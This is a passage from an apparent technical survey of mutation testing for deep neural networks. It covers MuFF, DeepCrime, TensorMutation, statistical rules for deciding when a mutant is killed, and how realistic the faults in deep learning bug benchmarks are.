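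In the tiny network, applying Neuron Inhibitor to A changes the output to 0.9·(1 − λ) − 0.3. At λ = 0.2 the output is 0.42, and at λ = 1 it is −0.30, the same as when the neuron is blocked. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" at λ = 2/3, where the output reaches zero. None of the older operators gives a tester this kind of control, and MuFF uses it to search for the mildest mutant that a dataset can still detect.

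The search starts with 20 copies of the original network, each trained separately, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set λ to the middle of the current range, which is 0.5 at the start.
2. Apply the operator once to each of the 20 networks and measure the accuracy of the 20 results.
3. Calculate the relative standard error of the average accuracy. If it is below 5%, the mutant counts as stable. Otherwise, make 20 more and check again, up to a total of 100.
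4. If the mutant is still unstable at 100, continue with the lower half of the range, since milder edits are usually more predictable.
5. If it is stable, test whether its accuracy differs enough from that of the originals to count as killed. Save a killed mutant and continue with the lower half, to look for a milder one. If the mutant survives, continue with the upper half.
6. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.0005.

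The relative standard error is the standard deviation of the mutants' accuracies, divided by the square root of the number of mutants and then by the average accuracy. If 20 mutants have an average accuracy of 60% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the relative standard error is 25 / √20 / 60, or about 9%, which is too high. With the same average and standard deviation, 80 mutants would bring it below 5%.

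The inhibitors did well on this check, needing an average of 20 to 29 mutants depending on the network, where the minimum is 20. On the steering network, the older weight and neuron operators needed 84 to 105, with any search that failed at 100 counted as 120. Kim and colleagues also found that MuFF's mutants distinguished strong test sets from weak ones better than DeepMutation++'s did.

However, the check covers only average accuracy, and two mutants can both be 80% accurate yet fail on entirely different inputs. Kim and colleagues made 20 Neuron Inhibitor mutants from one gaze network. Average accuracy on that network usually settled after 20 or 40 mutants, but the 20 mutants disagreed on 66% of the inputs, only slightly less than with Gaussian fuzzing. A stable average is enough for deciding whether a test set detects a drop in accuracy, but it is a weaker basis for comparing a mutant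 with a real fault input by input.

### What the edits resemble

The DeepCrime team considers edits to a trained network unlikely to occur in practice. Kim and colleagues, who include all three members of that team, built a tool that changes individual weights, but they concede that such changes are hard to link to any real fault.

Some real events resemble these mutations. A memory error or a damaged file can corrupt stored weights. Developers also delete or round weights on purpose to make a network smaller, which is much like blocking neurons or reducing precision. But a test set that catches these storage and compression problems may well miss a mislabelled dataset or a bad learning rate.

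Edits to a trained network are also likely to behave differently from mistakes in training. If a developer leaves out a neuron before training, the other neurons can learn to compensate, but if a tool blocks the same neuron afterwards, the rest of the network still depends on its output. A fault during training tends to change weights throughout the network in a coordinated way, whereas a post-training operator damages only a few.

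Kim and colleagues found some indirect evidence of such a difference. They compared the distributions of neuron activity in mutants made by MuFF and DeepCrime, and MuFF's mutants were consistently more similar to one another than to DeepCrime's. The evidence is inconclusive because DeepCrime's mutants are not real faults either.

The case for post-training mutation is therefore mostly practical. It produces mutants in seconds or minutes, whereas retraining can take hours, and it allows very small adjustments. A tester can raise λ from 0.30 to 0.31, but there are no intermediate steps between the right loss function and the wrong one. As Ojdanic and colleagues found for ordinary software, a mutant that looks nothing like a bug can still behave like one.

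Some uses of mutants do not require them to resemble real faults. In DeepMutation++'s *Robustness Analysis*, Hu and colleagues use randomly edited mutants to find inputs on which a network is easily disturbed. They ranked film reviews by how many mutants of a recurrent network gave a different answer from the original, then attacked the original with small changes to the input. The attack took 1.18 rounds on average for the 100 reviews on which the mutants differed most, and 16.38 for the 100 on which they differed least.

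### Learning the edits from examples

For uses that need realistic faults, a tool would ideally reproduce the effect of a training mistake without the training. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tried to learn this effect from examples. An early proof of concept fine-tuned a language model for code to rewrite the weights of one small network, but treating weights as text scales badly. TensorMutation instead uses a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as input. The points of the graph are neurons, and the lines are the connections between them.

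Real bugs paired with their fixes would be the ideal examples, but researchers can reproduce too few of them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used DeepCrime to inject faults into 71 small classifiers, producing 25,252 pairs, each made up of a healthy network and its mutant. The faults came from 11 operators, all of which change the training program rather than the training data.

The two networks in a pair have to be comparable weight by weight, which they normally wouldn't be. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so two training runs can reach much the same solution with the neurons in a different order. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would then be meaningless. To prevent this, Ahmed and colleagues gave both networks in each pair the same random starting point and removed other sources of randomness, so that any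 difference came from the planted fault.

Once trained, the graph network takes a healthy network and a requested mutation, such as a particular reduction in the learning rate, and predicts a change for every weight and bias. The tool adds these changes to the original values. If the mutation changes an activation function, the tool also replaces that function.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this on nine classifiers not used in training. They used cosine similarity to measure whether the predicted changes pointed in the right direction, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. The median was 0.227, so the graph network had learned a little. The typical error was 1.03 times the size of the true change, slightly worse than the score of exactly 1 for predicting no change at all.

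They also compared which inputs the predicted mutants and the retrained ones got wrong, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical behaviour. The median overlap was 0.232, compared with 0.126 for a control that used edits of the same size in random directions. The predicted mutants scored higher than the control on only five of the nine classifiers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

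In the final test, which used 12 real faults, TensorMutation's mutants resembled the faults significantly more than DeepMutation++'s did, with a median overlap of 0.181 against 0.058. Their median was also higher than those of DeepCrime's mutants and the random edits, but neither difference was significant. The random edits had a median of 0.117, about twice that of DeepMutation++, so much of the improvement over DeepMutation++ may come from changing the weights by a suitable amount rather than in the right direction.

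All the networks in these tests were fully connected classifiers, and the largest used to develop the method had about 670,000 connections. Ahmed and colleagues have not tested the method on other kinds of network, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition, or on faults in the training data.

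## Deciding whether a mutant is detected and setting how hard it is to detect

However a tool makes its mutants, someone has to decide whether a test set has detected them. Retraining complicates this decision because it can change a network's answers even without a mutation.

### Why one wrong answer is not enough

Kim and colleagues' experiments on DeepMutation++ show how much a classifier's answers change between trainings of the same program. The researchers made 20 equivalent "mutants" from one trained digit classifier by removing a dropout layer, and all 20 agreed on every training image. When the 20 came from separate trainings, they disagreed on 0.99% of the images, or about 600 out of 60,000, and no fault caused any of those disagreements.

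Ma and colleagues started from the traditional rule, under which a test set kills a mutant if the mutant gets at least one input wrong that the original gets right. They found that a large test set kills mutants too easily under this rule for the usual mutation score to be informative, so DeepMutation counts classes instead. A test input kills a class of a mutant if the original correctly assigns the input to that class and the mutant does not. The score is

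killed classes, summed over all mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes).

If a test set for digits kills three classes of one mutant and seven of another, its score is (3 + 7) / (2 × 10), or 0.5.

This measure is finer, but a single image is still enough to kill a class. The MNIST test set contains roughly 1,000 images of each digit, so a retrained copy with no fault will probably misclassify, in several classes, at least one image that the original got right. These errors would raise the score just as a mutant's would. The score also works only for classifiers, so it does not apply to a network that outputs a steering angle.

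Another option is to require a fixed drop in accuracy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) compared thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% with a statistical rule of their own. They produced 23,760 mutated networks using operators from DeepMutation and MuNN.

In one experiment, a digit classifier was trained with more and more of the images of the digit 0 deleted. The statistical rule detected the fault once 75% of those images were gone. The 1% threshold detected nothing until 99% were gone, and even then only in 21 of 25 runs. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with 5% or 10% of one class mislabelled, some runs crossed the 1% threshold and others did not, so the verdict depended on which run a tester looked at.

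### The statistical rule

Jahangirova and Tonella's solution is to compare two groups of networks rather than two networks. DeepCrime uses their rule with a stricter setting. It treats the 20 trainings of the mutated program as one mutant, and measures their accuracy and that of the 20 original networks on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if two conditions hold:

- the difference in accuracy between the two groups is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05;
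- the size of the difference, measured by Cohen's d, is at least 0.5.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fault had no effect. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Jahangirova and Tonella required a d of at least 0.2, below which an effect is conventionally considered negligible.

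With 20 networks in each group, a difference becomes significant only when d reaches roughly 0.6. At DeepCrime's default setting, the second condition therefore rarely changes whether a mutant counts as detected, though it would matter to someone who trained each version hundreds of times.

A detectable difference can still be tiny. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained DeepCrime's digit classifier 200 times and got an average accuracy of 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. If a mutant's accuracy varies by about as much, DeepCrime can kill it for a drop of 0.04 points, or four more misclassified digits in 10,000. On a network whose accuracy varies by several points between training runs, the same rule would miss a much larger drop in accuracy.

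The repeated training is slow. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison on one small digit-recognition network in which mutation analysis took over 123 hours with DeepCrime and under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++.

### Killing probability, triviality and redundancy

The statistical rule gives a single result for a whole test set. To find which inputs reveal a fault, Humbatova and colleagues pair each original network with one mutated network. An input's killing probability is the share of pairs in which the original gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong, so an input for which this happens in five of the 20 pairs has a killing probability of 0.25.

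Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate of an input's killing probability. If the input kills the mutant in five of the 20, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.43. Humbatova and colleagues calculate this interval for every input and treat two killing probabilities as different only if their intervals don't overlap.

Killing probabilities can also be above zero when there is no fault. Suppose a network classifies a blurry digit correctly in half of its training runs. If a tester retrains the same program and treats the copies as a mutant, the original will be right and the copy wrong in about a quarter of the pairs. A killing probability of 0.25 is therefore no evidence of a fault on this input, but it is fairly good evidence on an input that the original always gets right.

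A mutant's triviality is its average killing probability over the training data, and DeepCrime calls a mutant trivial if this is at least 0.90. This threshold is very high. A network that guesses among ten digits is wrong about 90% of the time, which is almost exactly at the threshold, and one that guesses among five speakers can't reach it because it is wrong only 80% of the time.

In the DeepCrime study, Humbatova and colleagues found no trivial mutants of their speaker recognition network, which distinguishes five speakers. But the mutants with a changed loss function had an average triviality of 0.794, about what guessing would produce, so many of them had probably learned nothing.

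A mutant is redundant if every input that kills some other mutant kills it too. For example, a network trained on 1% of the data will probably fail on almost every input that defeats a network trained on 70% of it. Any test that detects the milder fault then detects the drastic one too, so including the drastic mutant only raises the score. When inputs kill mutants with some probability, redundancy becomes a matter of degree. Humbatova and colleagues take the inputs on which the two mutants clearly differ and calculate the share on which the mutant that is supposedly harder to kill has the lower killing probability.

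### DeepCrime's mutation score

Many operators have a setting that can vary over a range, such as the percentage of training data to delete. DeepCrime's mutation score for such an operator measures how much of that range a test set can detect compared with the training data. The training data is the reference because damage to a network usually shows most clearly on the examples it learned from.

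Humbatova and colleagues give the example of an operator that can delete up to 99% of the data. Suppose the training data kill every mutant from 5% upwards, while the test set kills only those from 25% upwards. The score is

(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.74 / 0.94 ≈ 0.79.

For an operator that chooses from a list, such as a list of loss functions, the score is the number of choices that both the training data and the test set kill, divided by the number that the training data kills. The overall score is the average across operators.

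This definition excludes equivalent mutants from the calculation, so a perfect score of 1 is possible. For example, it excludes mutants that delete less than 5% of the data, because the deletion has no detectable effect even on the training data.

However, the score gives every percentage point the same weight. More than half of the range in the example consists of mutants that lost over half of their training data, which any reasonable test set should detect. A test set that detects mutants only once 50% of the data is removed would still score 0.52. The score is therefore useful for comparing two test sets, but it is not the probability that a test set will detect a real mistake.

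### Searching for a fault that is killable but not trivial

If the user does not choose a percentage, DeepCrime finds one by binary search, which MuFF later applied to λ. DeepCrime has no stability check, but it first makes sure that the most drastic setting is killable. It then repeatedly halves the range until it is narrow enough, which was five percentage points in Humbatova and colleagues' experiments.

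For the test set in the example, which detects deletions from 25% upwards, the search would go like this:

| Data deleted | Killed? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | yes | 0% to 99% |
| 49.5% | yes | 0% to 49.5% |
| 24.8% | no | 24.8% to 49.5% |
| 37.1% | yes | 24.8% to 37.1% |
| 30.9% | yes | 24.8% to 30.9% |
| 27.8% | yes | 24.8% to 27.8% |

The search ends with a mutant trained without 27.8% of the data, which is close to the mildest mutant this test set can detect. Finding it requires testing six settings, training mutants 120 times and training the original model 20 times. If the settings have no natural order, as with the choice of loss function, the tool has to try every one.

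The search selects mutants that are hard to detect, which doesn't make them realistic. The size of a developer's mistake doesn't depend on what the test set can detect. One developer may lose 2% of the data and never notice, while another may set a learning rate that ruins the network.

Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues (2026) measure resistance and realism separately in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*. They call a mutant resistant if inputs rarely kill it and the inputs that do kill it rarely kill other mutants. They can calculate resistance from the mutants alone, but to measure realism they also need a real fault to compare the mutant with. A search that doesn't use real faults can therefore produce realistic mutants only by luck.

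### Which of DeepCrime's mutants were killable

Humbatova and colleagues tried DeepCrime on the four systems that Kim and colleagues later used for MuFF, and on a fifth that predicts film ratings. Twenty of the 24 operators applied to at least one system. Those 20 operators gave 670 settings in total, and the team trained a model 20 times with each setting, for a total of 13,400 training runs.

Two operators never produced a killable mutant. One removes the validation data. The other changes the dropout rate, the share of neurons that a dropout layer switches off during training, but it applied to only two of the systems. Jahangirova and Tonella had also found that three operators from the older tools never worked: shuffling the training data, duplicating some of it, and changing biases in the finished network. A tester would learn nothing from any of these five operators, even though they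 all imitate plausible events.

Deleting training data was detectable over 75% to 97% of its range, depending on the system. Its average triviality never exceeded 0.131, so the damage was usually detectable but not overwhelming. Changing the loss function produced 12 of the 13 trivial mutants and had the highest average triviality on four of the five systems.

The proportion of killable mutants that were redundant varied widely between systems. It was about half for the digit and speaker systems, 4 of 43 for film ratings, 6 of 66 for gaze and 37 of 40 for steering. Without one exceptionally hard mutant, made by mislabelling 18.75% of one class, only seven of the steering mutants were redundant. Redundancy is therefore not a very stable property of a tool, because it can depend heavily on a single mutant.

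### Sensitivity to weak test sets

A useful set of mutants should give a good test set a clearly higher score than a bad one. Humbatova and colleagues therefore compared the tools by sensitivity, the measure that Thomas and colleagues later used for muPRL:

(strong score − weak score) / strong score.

The strong set was the ordinary test set. For digits and speakers, the weak set contained only the inputs that the network classified with a confidence of 1, because small changes tend to show up first on uncertain inputs. This left 4,813 of the 10,000 digits. For gaze and steering, the weak set excluded the inputs on which the network's error was normally lowest or most consistent, because damage shows up most clearly on those inputs.

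DeepCrime's sensitivity on the digit recognition system was 88%, compared with 14% for DeepMutation++. DeepCrime's was also higher on the other three systems in the comparison, which excluded the film rating system because DeepMutation++ did not run on it.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the two tools' scores were calculated differently. For DeepMutation++, Humbatova and colleagues took the share of mutants that each input killed and averaged it over all inputs, so the score changes gradually. If a mutant fails on 6% of the strong set and 5% of the weak set, the sensitivity is 17%. Under DeepCrime's rule, each set either kills the same mutant or doesn't, so the sensitivity could be 0% or 100%. Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from this all-or-nothing rule rather than from better mutants.

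In the MuFF study, Kim and colleagues removed this problem by using DeepCrime's definitions of killing and mutation score for all the tools. They also applied MuFF's search and stability check to the DeepMutation++ operators, so they tested an improved version of DeepMutation++. The table shows both sets of results.

| System | DeepMutation++ (2021) | DeepCrime (2021) | DeepMutation++ with search (2025) | DeepCrime (2025) | MuFF (2025) |
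|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14% | 88% | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| Speakers | 27% | 45% | 7% | 47% | 92% |
| Eye gaze | 17% | 33% | 1% | 26% | 29% |
| Steering | 3% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 89% |

Under the same definition of detection, DeepCrime was still more sensitive than DeepMutation++ in every comparison, though only slightly on the steering task. MuFF was more sensitive than both, by an average of 25 percentage points over DeepCrime and 60 over DeepMutation++. So a tool like MuFF, which only edits trained networks, can be more sensitive than one like DeepCrime, whose operators imitate real mistakes.

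Individual operators vary widely around these averages. On digits, Gaussian fuzzing from DeepMutation++ reached 97% with MuFF's search added, while none of the other DeepMutation++ operators exceeded 2%. This suggests that fine control over the amount of damage matters more than which tool an operator comes from. The 2025 averages also leave out operators whose mutants were all unstable or impossible to kill, and DeepCrime's 26% on gaze comes from only three operators.

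Some of MuFF's advantage may be due to how it was evaluated. If the search found usable mutants with the training data and the strong test set but not with the weak set, Kim and colleagues assumed a sensitivity of 100%. This is usually reasonable, because a test set that can't kill any mutants is weak. But in their preliminary tests on gaze and steering, the search with the weak set sometimes failed because no candidate mutant was stable, which doesn't show that the set is weak. They also chose Weight Inhibitor's 5% ratio after looking at sensitivity on the same four systems.

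The weak sets in both studies were smaller as well as easier, so sensitivity mixes the effects of size and difficulty. Jahangirova and Tonella had separated these effects by building easy and difficult test sets of equal size. On their first digit network, the easy set killed 33% of the mutants and the difficult set killed 70%. The difficult set also scored higher on the three other classifiers, though by only five points on one of them. Mutation scores therefore depend on the quality of the tests as well as their number.

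High sensitivity doesn't indicate that mutants are realistic either. Searching for the mildest killable fault produces mutants that strong tests barely detect and weak tests narrowly miss, and such mutants raise sensitivity.

### Verdicts that depend on the training runs

DeepCrime's rule was meant to account for chance, but its result still depends on one set of 20 trainings. Tambon and colleagues tested how often a different set would change the result. They trained 200 ordinary digit-recognition networks, then another 200 for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They repeatedly drew 20 networks from each of two groups and applied DeepCrime's rule.

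| Training data deleted | Share of comparisons in which the rule declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

A test with a significance level of 0.05 should raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons, so the 6% in the first row is roughly the expected rate. Tambon and colleagues nevertheless consider it a serious flaw, because the rule is distinguishing a network from itself.

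The middle rows are more worrying because, at 9.29% or 12.38%, two teams with the same program, data and test set would disagree about half the time. Among the networks that Humbatova and colleagues published, the test set killed the mutant that had lost 9.29% of its data, failed to kill the one that had lost 12.38%, and killed the one that had lost 18.57%. Binary search assumes that more damage is always easier to detect, so one unlucky verdict can send it into the wrong half of the range. By design, the search also converges on the region where the verdicts are least reliable.

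Tambon and colleagues propose estimating the probability of a kill instead of a yes or no. They train each version 200 times, repeat DeepCrime's comparison 100 times with random groups of 20, and count the kills. Their prior is uniform, treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* kills in 100 comparisons, Bayes' rule updates the prior to a Beta(1 + *k*, 101 − *k*) distribution. With 47 kills, the distribution centres on about 0.47.

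The 200 networks are only a sample, so Tambon and colleagues resample them 100 times and average the resulting distributions. They then measure how far the average lies from two ideal cases, one in which every comparison results in a kill and one in which none does. The ratio of the two distances is above 1 if the average is closer to the first case. They cautiously suggest counting a mutant as killed only if the ratio is at least 1.15. On digits, only the mutant that had lost 30.93% of its data reached this threshold. The mutants that had lost 9.29% and 12.38% both had a ratio of 1.00, which is no evidence either way.

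This shows more clearly which mutants are borderline, and it gives similar mutants similar results. But it needs ten times as many trainings, and it only estimates how often a mutant would be killed in a test with 20 trainings. Someone who can run 200 trainings could instead report the difference in average accuracy with a confidence interval, which would be more precise and easier to interpret. The cut-offs for the ratio also come partly from Tambon and colleagues' own results on three systems, so they may not suit other systems.

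### When extra tests undo a kill

In an ordinary test suite, a killed mutant stays killed however many tests are added, because the test that failed is still there. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* that DeepCrime's rule lacks this property, called monotonicity. The rule compares the average accuracy of the original and the mutant over the whole test set. Adding many inputs that both get right, or that both get wrong, shrinks the difference between the averages, which may then no longer be significant.

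They demonstrated this with a digit classifier and a mutant trained with a different batch size, the number of examples the network processes before updating its weights. They enlarged the test set 100 images at a time and checked at each step whether it killed the mutant. It did with 800 images but not with 900.

How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. If a team only watches overall accuracy, adding easy tests makes a fault harder to notice, and the rule correctly reflects that. But a tester who uses mutants to decide which inputs to add needs a score that does not fall when harmless inputs are added.

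The proposed repair is to evaluate each input separately. The tester counts how many of the 20 original networks and how many of the 20 mutated ones get the input right. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the fault had no effect on whether networks get that input right.

| Original: right / wrong | Mutant: right / wrong | p-value | Does the input kill the mutant? |
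|---|---|---|---|
| 17 / 3 | 11 / 9 | 0.082 | no |
| 18 / 2 | 11 / 9 | 0.031 | yes |

A test set kills the mutant if at least one of its inputs does. This rule is monotonic, since adding inputs doesn't change the results for existing ones and so can't undo a kill. Because one killing input is a weak requirement, Kim and colleagues also propose counting the killing inputs, so that two test sets that kill the same mutants can be compared. Users can require a minimum number of killing inputs to accept a kill.

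The new rule can miss faults that the old one detects easily. If all 20 original networks get an input right, at least five of the 20 mutated ones must get it wrong for the difference to be significant. A fault that makes predictions slightly less reliable on thousands of inputs could noticeably lower average accuracy while producing very few killing inputs.

The rule can also produce false alarms. A large test set involves thousands of separate significance tests, and some borderline inputs will show a significant difference by chance even if the "mutant" is only a retrained copy of the original. DeepMutation's rule had the same problem, because one unlucky input was enough to kill a mutant. Requiring more killing inputs would help, but the right number depends on the test set's size and how many borderline inputs it contains. Kim and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the rule to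 future work.

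## Collecting real faults to compare mutants with

To find out whether mutants behave like real mistakes, researchers need real faults that they can run alongside the mutants. Several collections exist for deep learning, but many of their faults are partly artificial.

### What a usable fault needs

To compare mutants with a real fault, researchers have to train both the faulty network and the corrected one, so they need two versions of the program that run, not just a description of the bug. They also need the developer's data, because a mistake that ruins training on one dataset may be harmless on another. A traceable source, such as a forum thread or a code revision, lets others check that somebody made the mistake and that the correction worked. Finally, networks trained with the two versions have to differ reliably, by more than networks from two training runs of the same version would.

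Few bug reports provide all of this. In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) examined 1,777 bugs from GitHub and 1,296 Stack Overflow posts. They could reproduce only 62 of the bugs (3.48%) and 38 of the posts (2.93%). The main obstacles were missing data and unstated versions of Python and its libraries. Most posts contained only a fragment of a program, which the researchers had to complete with default settings.

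The percentages partly reflect the researchers' selection criteria. They also rejected bugs that needed a Python version older than 3.6, bugs in frameworks other than TensorFlow and Keras, and posts that were not about bugs. None of the online faults in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, the main source of DeepCrime's operators, passed these filters.

### The main collections

The 100 faults that Morovati and colleagues reproduced form a benchmark called defect4ML (also spelled Defects4ML). Each fault comes with the faulty and fixed programs, the data, a list of required libraries and a test that triggers it.

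Other benchmarks began as test material for a particular tool. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) collected 41 faulty Keras programs to evaluate a method for locating faults. Thirty came from Stack Overflow posts with a score of at least 5, and 11 from GitHub. *DeepFD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) started from 3,003 posts and 2,328 code revisions that earlier studies had gathered, added some recent posts, and kept only Keras programs that train badly without crashing. The paper reports 58 faults, although a later count of the published files found 52. SFData, which Wu and colleagues built for a repair tool, contains 146 faults from Stack Overflow, all involving arrays of the wrong shape. TFBugs2018, the oldest of the five, contains 151 bugs in TensorFlow programs, which Zhang and colleagues collected to study their causes and symptoms.

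These benchmarks overlap. Of DeepFD's 52 faults, 34 come from the same posts and code revisions as faults in DeepLocalize, though Cao and colleagues reconstructed them independently. Defects4ML includes another 18 taken from DeepLocalize.

The usual source of data faults is *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019), which gathered 14 real datasets with missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistent entries or wrong labels, and tested whether cleaning them improves classifiers. The errors are mostly genuine, but nobody knows the correct values, so Li and colleagues relied on cleaning algorithms that can only estimate them. Ahmed and colleagues later needed a "fixed" version of each dataset, so they tried the available algorithms and kept the result on which a network performed best. This is a reasonable workaround, but it makes the size of the fault depend partly on which repair helped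 most.

Many real data errors also make no reliable difference to performance. Li and colleagues ran 560 comparisons on outliers, varying the dataset, the cleaning method and the classifier. Cleaning significantly improved performance in 31% of them, worsened it in 8% and made no significant difference in the other 61%. Wrong labels are the weakest part of the collection. Only one dataset had genuine ones, so Li and colleagues added them to four others by flipping 5% of the labels in one or more classes, which is itself a form of mutation.

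### Four conditions for a realistic fault

In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (latest version October 2026), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues checked how faithful the five program benchmarks are to their sources. They had to discard 185 of the 490 entries. Twenty of the discarded entries in TFBugs2018 were "how to" questions. Seven in Defects4ML contained no bug, because the faulty and fixed programs were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements.

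Two of the researchers independently compared the remaining 305 faults with the original posts and code, using four conditions:

1. The faulty program matches the one in the source.
2. The fix matches a fix given in the source.
3. The training data are the data that the source mentions.
4. The training data are realistic, meaning an established dataset, a carefully collected one or the output of a sensible formula, rather than random numbers.

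The researchers ignored changes that do not affect training, such as extra print statements. They also counted a fix as a match if it used only some of the suggestions in a Stack Overflow answer.

| Benchmark | Faults examined | Faulty program matches | Fix matches | Data match | Data realistic | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 |
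| DeepFD | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 |
| Total | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 |

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. SFData lowers this share because people who ask about array shapes often post placeholder data. Without SFData, 46 of 163 faults (28%) met the conditions, which is still low for benchmarks of "real" faults.

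Failing the fourth condition is less serious than failing any of the first three. One developer wanted to classify MNIST digits, but the posted program trained on 10,000 rows of 128 ones and 10,000 rows of 128 zeros. DeepFD uses the same data, so its reconstruction meets the third condition and fails the fourth. The fault is unrepresentative but real, because a developer wrote that program. When a reconstruction fails one of the first three conditions, the benchmark contains something other than what the developer reported.

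### How reconstruction changes a fault

One fault in DeepLocalize comes from a developer who trained a network on Phenols-toxicity.csv. The network predicted zero whenever the correct value was negative. According to the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, the cause was the last layer's use of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

Wardat and colleagues used a list of correct values that the developer had posted to illustrate the errors, instead of the original file. They arranged the list in eight columns and used it as the whole dataset. The original task was to predict toxicity from a set of input features, but the reconstruction has only toxicity values in an arbitrary arrangement, and a network with 17 parameters. Wardat and colleagues report a loss of 0.37 before the fix and 0.63 after it, so it isn't clear that the fix helped.

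The second example, from DeepFD, has the right data but the wrong fix. A developer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing. According to the accepted answer, the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, probably because of a typo, and correcting this would raise accuracy to 95%. DeepFD's fixed version corrects the typo, but it also changes the batch size and the activation functions of the last two layers. One of these changes replaces softmax, the standard choice for picking one of ten digits, with a function normally used for yes-or-no questions.

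An earlier experiment suggests that the extra changes did little. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, ran automatic repair tools on this fault. Three could change activation functions and batch sizes but not how the program prepares its data. None of the three averaged above 13% accuracy, compared with 99% for DeepFD's fix. The typo was probably the whole fault, although the benchmark lists several parts.

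The same five researchers wrote *Repairing DNN Architecture* and the later study of realism. In 2023 they checked DeepFD against its sources and kept nine of its 58 faults, including this one and the one with rows of ones and zeros, both of which they now use as examples of unrealistic faults. Judging how closely a reconstruction matches a forum thread is therefore partly subjective, although their current conditions are more explicit.

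Some faulty programs in DeepLocalize train for fewer epochs or on less data than the originals, which alone can lower accuracy. DeepLocalize invented the whole fix in roughly a third of the 17 cases where its fix did not match. Several faulty programs in DeepFD train on 20% less data than the original, and the fixed versions restore the missing data. DeepCrime has a mutation operator that also removes training data, so these "real" faults contain a mutation.

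### Running the faults again

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, although only 47 met every condition. They dropped the two conditions on data for the SFData benchmark because an array of the wrong shape stops a program whatever numbers it contains. This raised the number of eligible faults in SFData from one to 44, and the other four benchmarks contributed 46.

Each faulty program and each fixed version ran 20 times. If the fault caused a crash, the faulty program had to crash every time and the fixed one had to finish every time. If it caused poor performance, the worst run of the fixed program had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, and the difference had to be statistically significant.

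By these criteria, they reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), and 46 of those were stable across all 20 runs. Old software caused 19 of the failures, including all four faults from TFBugs2018. Among the 29 faults from Defects4ML, four failed because the programs produced errors, two because the fixed version performed worse than the faulty one, and nine because the two versions did not differ significantly. Only 12 of that benchmark's original 100 faults were both realistic and reproducible.

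Of the 46 stable faults, 29 are shape errors from SFData. These crash the program, so they can't be used to compare the inputs that reveal a mutant with those that reveal a real fault. That leaves at most 17 faults: 12 from Defects4ML, three from DeepLocalize and two from DeepFD.

But the rule for poor performance is strict. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the two averages must be almost four standard deviations apart before the accuracies from 20 runs of each version are likely not to overlap. DeepCrime can count a mutant as killed when the averages are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Some of the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues could not reproduce may therefore be real but mild, and DeepCrime would have counted a mutant of the same severity as killed.

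### Faults with several parts

Jahangirova and colleagues measured how often real faults combine several mistakes by counting the separate changes between each faulty program and its fixed version, which they called fault components. They found 547 components in the 305 faults, an average of 1.8 per fault. 38% of the faults had more than one component, whereas DeepCrime inserts only one at a time.

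They also checked by hand which components of each fault DeepCrime's operators could produce. They counted a fault as one DeepCrime could produce if its operators covered every component, even if that meant applying the tool several times.

| Benchmark | Average components per fault | Faults DeepCrime could form | Components DeepCrime could form |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 1.2 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 25 |
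| DeepLocalize | 2.5 | 19 of 38 | 64 of 93 |
| DeepFD | 3.2 | 19 of 36 | 89 of 114 |
| Defects4ML | 2.1 | 23 of 68 | 61 of 142 |
| SFData | 1.2 | 1 of 142 | 4 of 173 |
| All | 1.8 | 62 of 305 (20%) | 218 of 547 (40%) |

The overall figures are unfair to DeepCrime. It works only with Keras, which rules out TFBugs2018, and it deliberately leaves out faults that crash the program, which rules out nearly all of SFData. Without these two benchmarks, its operators could form 43% of the faults and 61% of the components.

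Even so, DeepCrime has no operators for two of the three most common components, wrong preparation of the data (69 cases) and a missing layer (41). It does have operators for the most common one, a wrong activation function (76). The comparison also covers only the kind of change. Jahangirova and colleagues did not create the corresponding mutants, so the 43% does not measure how many of them would behave like the real fault.

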